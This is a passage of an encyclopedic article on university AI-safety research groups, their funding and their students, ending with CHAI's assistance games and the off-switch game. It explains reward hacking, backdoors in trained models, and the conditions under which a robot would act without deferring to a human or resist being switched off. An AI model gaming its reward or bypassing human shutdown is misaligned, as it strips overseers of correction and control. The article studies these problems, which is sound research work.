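# University Groups in Empirical AI Safety: The Researchers They Trained and What They Contributed

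## The empirical safety agenda and how universities came to it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial-intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their designers did not intend. The empirical safety agenda is the part of the field that experiments on existing machine-learning systems. Researchers provoke a failure in a model, measure it and test a remedy. Some people call this prosaic safety or prosaic alignment, because it assumes that very powerful AI may come from present methods without new insight into how intelligence works.

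Around 2016, a few professors' laboratories and research centres, at first mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford, began to train doctoral students in this work. Many of those students later joined the safety teams of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some founded their own organisations.

### Theory first, then experiment

Much of the earlier research on the dangers of advanced AI was theoretical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent nonprofit in Berkeley, had the best-known programme. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that testing alone could not justify trust in a machine much cleverer than its makers. Such a machine might find plans its programmers had never imagined, so good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence about behaviour outside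 it. They wanted a formal account of the problem first.

MIRI's research agenda used chess as an analogy. Claude Shannon had to describe the game as a tree of possible moves, which no computer can build in full, before anyone could justify confidence in a practical chess program. The agenda's open problems therefore concern idealised reasoners, such as how an agent should make decisions or how it should reason about mathematical statements that it lacks the time to prove. MIRI's web page for the agenda also gives a practical reason for working on basic theory, which seemed most likely to stay useful because little was known about the design of future systems.

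Researchers on both the theoretical and empirical sides of AI safety have cited one old experiment. A genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects designs, was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. Instead it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein use the experiment to argue that tests are insufficient and that designers need theory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) mentions a similar circuit as one case of a failure that occurs in many different systems, and suggests experiments to induce the failure and test solutions. The paper describes its focus as "the empirical study of practical safety problems in modern machine learning systems".

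Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, later named the two styles Engineering and Philosophy in his essay *More Is Different for AI*. Engineering starts from problems that existing systems already have, including minor ones that will probably get worse. Philosophy starts from the limit of very advanced systems and allows thought experiments that no present system could carry out, such as Nick Bostrom's machine that pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else. Steinhardt thinks people who take the two approaches mostly disagree about what the main risks are and what to do.

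An obvious weakness of the experimental approach is that a remedy may work on a weak system only because the system is weak. Taylor et al. (2016), in a MIRI agenda that moved some way towards machine learning, count a technique as unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system never discovering a certain fact or strategy. No experiment on a present model can fully establish that a technique avoids this problem. But experiments can quickly show that an idea fails, which probably helps explain why the empirical agenda suited doctoral students, who need results within a few years.

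### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems* appeared in June 2016. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, explained the motive for it in a podcast that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute. While working on speech recognition, he had seen systems do almost as well as people on clean recordings of unaccented speakers, then fail badly on accents and background noise. The literature on such failures was scattered across largely unconnected subfields. He found writers like Bostrom thought-provoking, but he wanted to stick to systems that people were building or would soon build. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, more bluntly called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

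The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Most of its examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries out actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward function. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, chosen a good one that takes too much effort to check often, or chosen a good one but had problems arise during learning. They illustrate all five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

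*Negative side effects.* A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase but cannot list every object in the building. A more general penalty would subtract from the reward the distance d(s_t, s_0) between the room's present state and its starting state, but the robot would then also resist changes it had not caused, including whatever other people were doing in the room. Comparing the actual future with the future in which the robot does nothing is better, although "doing nothing" is hardly neutral for a robot that is holding a heavy box. The paper proposes a simple test of whether an agent learns to avoid vases without explicit instruction, using a toy world with a block to move and many vases, laid out differently in every episode.

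*Reward hacking.* A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut off its camera. Measures that look sensible can be gamed too. Bleach use may track cleaning well in an ordinary week, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. One suggested defence is a trip wire, a deliberate loophole that the designers monitor so they can stop the agent as soon as it exploits the loophole. Amodei and colleagues add that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and avoid it.

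*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising an agent when checking every case is impractical. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't practically ask everyone in the office about every object. The paper proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward in only a small fraction of cases and has to learn signals that predict it and are easier to obtain. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs, uses a closely related idea.

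Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, so *safe exploration* requires ruling out dangerous errors in advance. A cleaning robot, for example, should experiment with mopping strategies but must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.

Distributional shift occurs when a system is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. For example, a robot may damage an office by using methods it learned on a factory floor. Besides performing poorly, a system in unfamiliar conditions often stays confident. One simple case has a standard correction. Let p₀ be the distribution of the training data and p* the distribution in use, and suppose that the inputs x change but their relation to the correct answer y does not, so that p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). Weighting each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x) then gives an estimate of how the model will perform in the new setting. The estimate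 becomes useless when the two distributions are far apart. The assumption that the relation stays the same also can't be tested, so the method can fail without anyone noticing.

These were proposals, and *Concrete Problems* reports no new experiments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, turned several of them into small simulated worlds. The agent sees one reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. Two standard algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well but failed where it differed from the hidden score. This was expected because neither algorithm had any mechanism for handling the difference. The exercise was useful for giving other researchers a set of test environments on which to try their own methods.

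Companies and universities shared the agenda from the start, though not equally. *Concrete Problems* (2016) had six authors, of whom four worked for companies and two were doctoral students. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, and John Schulman was at OpenAI. Steinhardt gave Stanford as his affiliation, and Paul Christiano gave Berkeley. By the end of that August, Amodei had moved to OpenAI.

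But professors had been calling for related work. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had drafted a broad programme, *Research Priorities*, around a 2015 conference, with comments from academics such as Thomas Dietterich and company researchers such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. It ranged from economics and law to computer security, and only a small part of it dealt with accidents. *Concrete Problems* was narrower, and a student could pick an experiment from it and start.

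### What "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" changed

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) revised the list after five years. This time the first author, Dan Hendrycks, was a doctoral student at Berkeley. The second, Nicholas Carlini, worked at Google. The other two, Schulman and Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 paper. Schulman was still at OpenAI, while Steinhardt had become a professor at Berkeley.

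| Problem in 2021 | What it covers | Relation to the 2016 list |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Rare events and deliberate attacks | Extends distributional shift and gives attackers a full share |
| Monitoring | Misuse, false confidence, hidden behaviour | New as a heading |
| Alignment | Objectives that reflect human values and hold up when a system optimises them | Takes in side effects and reward hacking |
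| Systemic safety | Machine learning for cyber-defence and for better institutional decisions | New |

Safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer have their own headings, but parts of both remain under alignment, in the passages on cautious behaviour and on values that are hard to measure.

Monitoring became part of the agenda because models had changed. In 2016 the typical worry was an agent with a badly written reward. By 2021 developers were training large models on internet data and finding out afterwards what the models could do. Larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned arithmetic without anyone setting out to teach it. Users of one image system discovered after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request improved the pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that large research groups should scan models for capabilities that nobody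 had yet observed, especially dangerous ones.

They also wanted work on backdoors. For example, an attacker who tampers with the training data of a face-recognition lock can make it open for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery, while it behaves normally for everyone else. They proposed testing backdoor detectors by planting known backdoors and checking that the detectors find them.

On robustness, the authors criticised how their own field modelled attackers. Most research on adversarial robustness, which is how well a system behaves on inputs chosen to make it fail, let the attacker add only a small disturbance δ to an image, with its size ‖δ‖ₚ below a fixed limit. Real attackers have no such limit. For example, a malicious program only has to get past the detector, and it can do that without looking almost identical to a harmless one.

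The same reasoning links robustness to alignment. When one neural network supplies the reward and a second is trained to maximise it, the training favours exploiting the first network's errors, much as an attacker would. On this view, reward hacking is partly a problem of adversarial robustness, and someone trained in computer vision could work on it without changing fields.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also notes that the earlier list keeps mainly to alignment and robustness, while the later one defines safety more broadly. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses all four headings as its key approaches to making AI systems safe and secure. The wider scope makes the field harder to measure, however. Hendrycks and colleagues define ML safety by its purpose, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare but extreme ones, so a paper on noisy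 images or malware may count as safety research or as ordinary machine learning depending on how one reads its purpose.

### How a doctoral group works, and how a company team differs

An American doctoral group consists of a professor, who serves as adviser, and the students the professor supervises, often with a few postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate). The university admits the students. Their pay comes from the adviser's grants, from teaching, or from fellowships they win themselves, which give them more freedom to choose a topic. Hendrycks, for example, acknowledged fellowships from the US National Science Foundation and the funder Open Philanthropy in *Unsolved Problems*.

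Students learn by writing papers, at first on problems their adviser suggests and later on problems they choose themselves. They submit the papers to conferences, where other researchers review them, and a thesis often consists largely of such papers. A doctorate takes about five years, though it took between five and seven for most of the doctoral alumni whose dates appear on the September 2026 version of the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page. Students usually leave when they have become most useful to the group.

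A company safety team mostly hires people who are already trained. Managers set the priorities and can move staff when a product needs them. The team can study models before release and has far more computing power than a professor can normally buy, but the company decides what the team may publish. A university student can spend two years on a question with no commercial value, but needs results that fit into a paper under their own name. This need probably favours work that one or two people can finish with modest equipment, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) or an attack on a public model.

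### Who counts as trained by a group

A researcher counts as trained by a group if one of its professors advised or co-advised the person's doctorate, or supervised the person as a postdoc. When professors from two groups share a student, both groups get credit. Someone whose only tie to a group is an internship, an engineering job, a joint paper or a listing on a centre's website counts as an affiliate.

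Christiano's case shows that a university affiliation on a paper is not enough to credit a safety group there with training the researcher. He listed Berkeley as his affiliation on *Concrete Problems*, but according to Filan (2021), his doctorate, finished in 2017, was in learning theory, and he went on to do alignment research at OpenAI. Berkeley trained him as a computer scientist, but no safety group there trained him.

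Centres' lists of their own people need the same care. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016 with a founding grant from Open Philanthropy, yet its alumni include Dorsa Sadigh, who began her doctorate in 2012. Rohin Shah, another alumnus, joined in his fourth year, after starting in program synthesis. Olivia Watkins had two advisers, Pieter Abbeel and Trevor Darrell, but only Abbeel appears among the centre's faculty.

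Hendrycks is the researcher most likely to be mistaken for a student of the Center for Human-Compatible AI's faculty, because the centre lists him as a doctoral student from 2018 to 2022 and names no adviser. His advisers were Steinhardt and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor known for her work on computer security, and neither is on the centre's faculty list. He therefore counts as their student, and his later work as director of the Center for AI Safety is connected to the Berkeley centre only through his past affiliation.

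## The grants and fellowships that paid for the first students

A doctoral student needs about five years of funding for a stipend, tuition and research expenses. Philanthropists provided this money for the early safety groups through grants to a research centre and fellowships for individual students. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker in San Francisco, supported both. It recommends grants, and a foundation called Good Ventures pays for many of them.

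### The grant that founded the Berkeley centre

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to the University of California, Berkeley, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist there and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, would lead it. The other investigators and collaborators were Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, and two professors each at Cornell and the University of Michigan.

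Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for wanting a centre. A centre would make it easier for researchers curious about AI safety to learn about the subject, and some of them might then build careers in it. People already in the field could spend more of their time on it and do better work. And a well-funded centre at a major university would help establish safety as a normal part of machine learning and AI research. Open Philanthropy had been studying how philanthropists build new academic fields, and had the impression that the successful ones very often funded new centres. It listed topics that the centre might work on, such as learning human values from text and video, but did not ask for a particular result.

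Open Philanthropy estimated that Russell already had roughly $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological dangers to humanity, had begun making research grants in 2015. A grant of $340,000 could pay for one or two doctorates but not for a centre, and Russell had already committed most of his funds or soon would. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Competition for those grants was severe, and Open Philanthropy did not expect a decision until some months after January 2017, so it went ahead without waiting. It knew of no other funder that would consider giving the centre substantial support in the near future.

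Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year, which was still less than Russell thought the centre could use. He estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year.

### Whether the forecast came true

Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast so that it could check its judgement later. It gave a 50% chance that, two years on, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

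The centre reported spending about $1.45 million in 2018, $2 million in 2019, and about $1.65 million in 2020, the pandemic year. So the forecast seems to have been wrong about spending, by about a year.

The part about reputation probably came true, though the evidence is partly circular. *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors by the charity Founders Pledge, calls the reputation of the centre's faculty excellent. But Founders Pledge relied on research by current and former Open Philanthropy staff, and on the field's growth it deferred to Daniel Dewey, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants. It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had given it several unrelated grants. Open Philanthropy usually scores a forecast itself when it considers renewing the grant, and logs the score in its own database. One failed forecast that was given a 50% chance wouldn't show bad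 judgement, because about half of such forecasts should fail if the forecaster is well calibrated.

### What the later grants bought

In November 2019, Open Philanthropy gave the centre another $200,000 over two years, which the centre planned to use for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. In January 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the yearly rate of its first grant to the centre. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* explains that the longer commitment and extra money would let the centre expand its research and its training of students.

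Some support for the centre went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate nonprofit. Open Philanthropy gave the initiative $705,000 over two years, partly to retain machine-learning researchers the initiative had hired. A later grant of $500,000 paid for interns' stipends, software and computing. These grants did not directly create doctoral places, but an internship could lead to one. Cynthia Chen and Lauro Langosco, for example, both interned at the centre and then did doctorates, at ETH Zurich and Cambridge respectively.

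In the 2020–21 academic year the centre was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students, according to Founders Pledge. CHAI (2022), the centre's own progress report, counted around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. Not all of them came into AI safety because of Open Philanthropy's grants. Some of the students held their own fellowships, and Russell, Abbeel and Dragan would presumably have had doctoral students without the centre. The grants let them take more students and gave those students a reason to work on safety.

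### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

From 2018 Open Philanthropy also paid students directly, through the Open Phil AI Fellowship. A call for applications, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), offered up to five years of support, with an annual stipend of $40,000, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs. Current and incoming doctoral students could apply, including those who already had funding but liked the programme's mission and community.

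The figures below come from Open Philanthropy's announcements of the five fellowship classes, beginning with *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) and continuing yearly through 2022. The amounts are estimates because future tuition fees and exchange rates were unknown.

| Class | Fellows | Estimated cost | Applicants | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | more than 180 | under 4% |
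| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | more than 175 | under 5% |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | more than 380 | under 3% |
| 2021 | 5 | $1,000,000 or $1,300,000 | 397 | about 1.3% |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | no figure given | unknown |

The 2021 entry has two amounts because the records conflict. Open Philanthropy reported $1,000,000 for four fellows but named five people. Good Ventures lists $1,300,000 for five fellows, which fits the list of names better. The 41 fellows therefore cost either $8.7 million or $9.0 million in total, or about $212,000 or $220,000 each.

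That is less than the $250,000 that five full years of stipend and research money would cost before tuition. One reason is that many fellows were partway through their degrees. According to *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice in UCSB's GradPost, support ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the doctorate, so a student chosen in the second year had fewer years left to fund. Another reason, in 2022, was that five of the eleven fellows had also won fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, and the two funders split their costs equally.

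Open Philanthropy chose fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the large-scale, long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research. It believed that AI might eventually change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, most likely for the better but with significant risks. Applicants did not have to propose a safety project. According to the 2020 notice, the fellowship was open to students interested in "any research topic within AI". Fellows had what Open Philanthropy called a broad mandate to decide which research was most valuable. It also planned to bring them together once or twice a year, hoping they would become a community.

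The fellows used this freedom, and only some of their work looks like safety research. In the 2018 class, Aditi Raghunathan at Stanford wanted to make machine learning provably reliable against adversaries, and Felix Berkenkamp at ETH Zurich worked on robots that learn without exceeding physical limits. Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon had built Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at no-limit poker. Aidan Gomez at Oxford, in the 2019 class, was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, which is hard to describe as safety research. In the 2020 class, Dan Hendrycks was building tests of how well a model's behaviour matches human values, and Ethan Perez at New York University studied how a system might learn to answer questions that people cannot. But Cody Coleman at Stanford, in the same class, was trying to make state-of-the-art models cheaper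 to produce.

According to the affiliations in the five announcements, more than half of the 41 fellows were at two universities, with 12 at Berkeley and 11 at Stanford. MIT and Oxford came next with four each. Some of the Berkeley fellows had advisers from the new safety groups. Smitha Milli had Dragan as one of her two advisers, Cassidy Laidlaw had both Russell and Dragan, and Jacob Steinhardt advised or co-advised Hendrycks, Frances Ding and Meena Jagadeesan. But many Berkeley fellows worked outside those groups. Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz, for instance, worked with Michael Jordan and other professors of mainstream machine learning. The fellowship put students like these in contact with people interested in AI risk, whom they might not have met through their own laboratories.

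Open Philanthropy's list of the grants, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, has no class after 2022, and the funder does not appear to have explained publicly why it stopped. The Future of Life Institute had started its own doctoral fellowships in 2021, and the two funders were soon choosing some of the same people. Duplication may have played a part, but that is a guess. Payments continued after the last class was chosen. Laidlaw deferred his fellowship until 2023, and a student who began a doctorate in 2022 could receive support until about 2027.

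### Government money

NSF, which pays for much of the academic computer science in the United States, opened a programme for this kind of research in 2023. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals by May 2023 and January 2024. "Learning-enabled" systems contain a component trained by machine learning. NSF wanted researchers to go beyond improving accuracy and design these systems so that their safety could be established with high confidence. It also wanted the systems to cope with extreme events and their operators to monitor them for unusual and unsafe behaviour.

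The first round awarded $10.9 million, according to NSF, and funded 11 projects, according to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab. That is about $1 million each, enough for a professor to support several students for a few years. ExecutiveGov reported that the funded topics included methods based on distributional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the whole range of rewards an action might bring, not just the average. Such methods can help a designer keep the program from taking actions that usually go well but occasionally end in disaster.

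NSF ran the programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million for NSF to pass on to researchers. NSF has since archived the programme and its call for proposals.

### Who was paying in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, according to an editor's note on Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). Its five-year grant to the Berkeley centre, made in 2021, ended around January 2026.

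The Future of Life Institute kept funding doctoral students for a few years after the Open Phil AI Fellowship stopped choosing new ones. Its Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship was for students who planned to work on AI existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity. It was also for existing doctoral students who could not otherwise afford to work on the subject. The last application deadline was November 21, 2025. *Fellowships*, the institute's overview of the programmes, says that it will take no applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders their direction.

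AI companies have also begun to pay outside researchers, but only for months at a time. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. OpenAI gives fellows a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentors, and expects a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end. Fellows receive credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic's 2026 fellowship lasts four months, requires neither a doctorate nor earlier publications, and has a computing budget of roughly $60,000 per fellow, according to Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications. An Open Phil AI fellow had $10,000 a year for all research expenses, so the company money may be more useful to a student who needs to run large experiments, but it doesn't last long enough to fund a doctorate.

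A newer government plan has a similar limit. DARPA and NSF have been preparing a joint forum called AI Forge, open only to universities, with grants of about $750,000 to $3 million, Granted AI reported. A nonprofit would run the forum, which DARPA and NSF hoped to launch in summer 2026, and researchers would have to open-source their results. But each project would last a year at most, so a professor who admits a student on one of these grants would need to find money for the other four years elsewhere.

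### Whether one funder chose the field's topics

The Berkeley centre depended mainly on one funder, Open Philanthropy. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, lists the centre's funding as of June 2022. It records more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and just over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy gave about 95% of that total, but its true share was somewhat lower because the list leaves out earlier support such as the Leverhulme grant. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, described the centre as supported by independent donors who shared an interest in its objective, which gives little idea of how much came from one of them.

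Dependence on this scale raises the worry that the funder's beliefs about AI decided which problems students worked on. A funder can have that effect without dictating topics if it chooses professors who already share its concerns, and Open Philanthropy said openly that it did so. It backed Russell partly because he seemed more focused on the risks it cared most about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Its fellowship also favoured applicants interested in AI's long-term effects. A student who thought present-day harms such as discrimination mattered most might reasonably have wondered whether to apply.

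Support from other funders is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research and NSF was spending partly Open Philanthropy's money. NSF emphasized extreme events and monitoring, which resemble two of the four headings in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, whose first author, Hendrycks, held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. The resemblance may be a coincidence, or may just mean that these are good topics, but an outsider could not count NSF as a fully independent judge of what mattered.

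Still, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues posted *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the Berkeley centre's main idea, in June 2016, two months before Open Philanthropy made its grant. The fellows' topics also count against the objection. A funder trying to steer the field would hardly have paid for work on poker, larger neural networks and cheaper training. It would be easier to criticise the funder for supporting research with no clear connection to safety, some of which might speed up the technology whose risks it was worried about. Fellows such as Liu and Ding did study the social effects of algorithms, so an interest in present-day harms did not disqualify them.

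Defenders can also argue that without one dominant funder, the field would probably have been smaller for at least several years, if Open Philanthropy was right that nobody else would fund the centre in 2016. Open Philanthropy's claim deserves some caution, because it was assessing a grant it wanted to make and NSF had not yet decided on Russell's application. But the sums Russell already had make the claim believable.

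On this evidence, Open Philanthropy had more influence over who entered the field, and how many, than over what they worked on. It could still have shaped topics in the long run, because the students it supported went on to write agendas and advise students of their own. Relying on a few funders also left later students exposed to those funders' decisions. Open Philanthropy's fellowship has named no class since 2022 and the Future of Life Institute's is on hold, so a student starting in 2027 can apply to neither.

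## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is part of Berkeley's larger AI research laboratory. Russell, its director, says its goal is to reorient AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". He means that designers should be able to prove that a system will work across a wide range of situations, including ones they did not expect, and not just show that it behaves well in tests.

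This aim is more theoretical than the experimental agenda of *Concrete Problems*. A proof needs a mathematical model, so the centre's main early results are theorems about simple games between a person and a robot. But many of its students became experimenters, and one of its best-known results is an attack on a program that plays Go.

### People and training

In September 2026, the Center for Human-Compatible AI listed ten faculty, seven research fellows, 20 doctoral students and 13 interns. The number of active people is probably lower. The list still describes one professor's July 2018 move to Princeton as a future event, and half of the doctoral students started in 2021 or earlier, so some have probably graduated.

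Besides Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, the faculty include Bart Selman at Cornell, Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan, and the psychologists Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo. Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, two newer Berkeley professors, work on health and social questions. Russell advises or co-advises at least 11 of the 20 doctoral students.

Students take an ordinary Berkeley doctorate and also attend the centre's weekly research meetings. CHAI's *Spotlights*, a set of student profiles from about 2017, describes some of the early research. Smitha Milli was studying how to make robots obedient but not too obedient, since people sometimes give orders that go against their own preferences. Daniel Filan was comparing designing an AI system to writing an employment contract, and Vael Gates was modelling how people infer each other's intentions.

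The internship programme took its first cohort in 2017. An intern usually joins a project run by a doctoral student or postdoc. Interns have included undergraduates, doctoral students from other universities and a software engineer who was changing careers. Erik Jenner interned with the doctoral student Adam Gleave, working on explaining learned reward functions, and began a doctorate under Russell in 2022. At least two other current doctoral students, Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li, were interns first.

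According to Russell, the centre's student researchers published 32 papers in the year to April 2023, and four students finished their doctorates. He listed five areas of work: assistance games, recommender systems, adversarial robustness, cooperation among several agents, and the social effects of AI. Assistance games are the centre's best-known idea, but a student there could easily spend a whole doctorate on one of the other areas.

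### Assistance games

An assistance game models a machine that tries to satisfy a person's preferences while uncertain what they are. The centre's version began as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a two-player game.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes someone's actions, assumes that the person is acting well, and infers a reward function that would explain the actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using this method to give a robot human values. A robot that observes someone making coffee every morning might adopt the goal of having coffee itself, when its job is to get coffee for the person. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is also a poor teacher, because they don't show the robot where the spare coffee is or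 what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

In CIRL the players are a human H and a robot R. The game starts with a random draw of an initial state s₀ and a parameter θ, which describes the human's preferences. The human observes θ, but the robot knows only the prior, meaning the probability of each possible θ before the game begins. At each step t both players see the state s_t and choose actions a^H and a^R. Both then receive the same reward, R(s_t, a^H, a^R; θ), and the world moves to a new state with probability T(s′ | s_t, a^H, a^R). The best pair of strategies maximises the expected value of

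Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because the players share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though no rule of the game requires either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignores the robot will make two staples. The robot can then infer only that θ is below one half. Its average estimate becomes 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples, the robot can infer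 that the preference is nearly even. It then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

Games in which two players each have private information are extremely hard to solve. In CIRL only the human has private information, the preferences θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a decision problem for a single actor. They proved that the robot can play optimally based only on the current state and its beliefs about θ. But the number of possible actions in the new problem still grew exponentially with the number of possible preferences. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential growth and also allowed for a human who is not perfectly rational. In their solutions to larger games, the human's best play included teaching the robot, and the robot interpreted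 those actions as teaching.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason.

In their game the robot has an action in mind whose value to the human, U, it does not know. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and that the human knows which. The options are worth:

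- Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for the human: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is better by 6, which is the average loss that the human prevents by stopping the bad action (0.3 × 20). In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot's incentive to let the human decide is never negative if the human chooses rationally, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Here, the robot learns from the human's choice whether the action's utility, U, is above or below zero.

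The result requires a robot that cares only about the human's reward and has sensible beliefs about it, and a human who knows what the action is worth and chooses accordingly. Asking the human must not reduce the reward, the game must happen only once, and the human's decision must be the robot's only source of further information.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, regardless of the action's value, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. Waiting is still better than acting at once as long as the human errs less than about 46% of the time. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot should wait only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good has no reason to wait if the human might err at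 all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it useless, because it would have no idea what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that adding more uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

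Other researchers varied the assumptions further. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and its main theorem reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers what happens if the game repeats, the human is irrational or getting feedback lowers the robot's utility. Small changes of these kinds can produce a robot that is not corrigible, meaning it does not let people correct it or shut it down. In the example above, the first robot would give up to 6 units of utility to ask the human, but the robot that is 99% sure would give up only 0.2.

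Andrew Garber, an intern at the centre, worked with Scott Emmons and Rohan Subramani on *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which examines the case in which a robot sees more of the world than the person does. Suppose the robot has seen that an action is worth +10, but the human, though rational, can't see this and would stop it. Waiting is then worth 0 and acting is worth 10. This is a worry for anyone who hopes to supervise machines that know much more than their supervisors.

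### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

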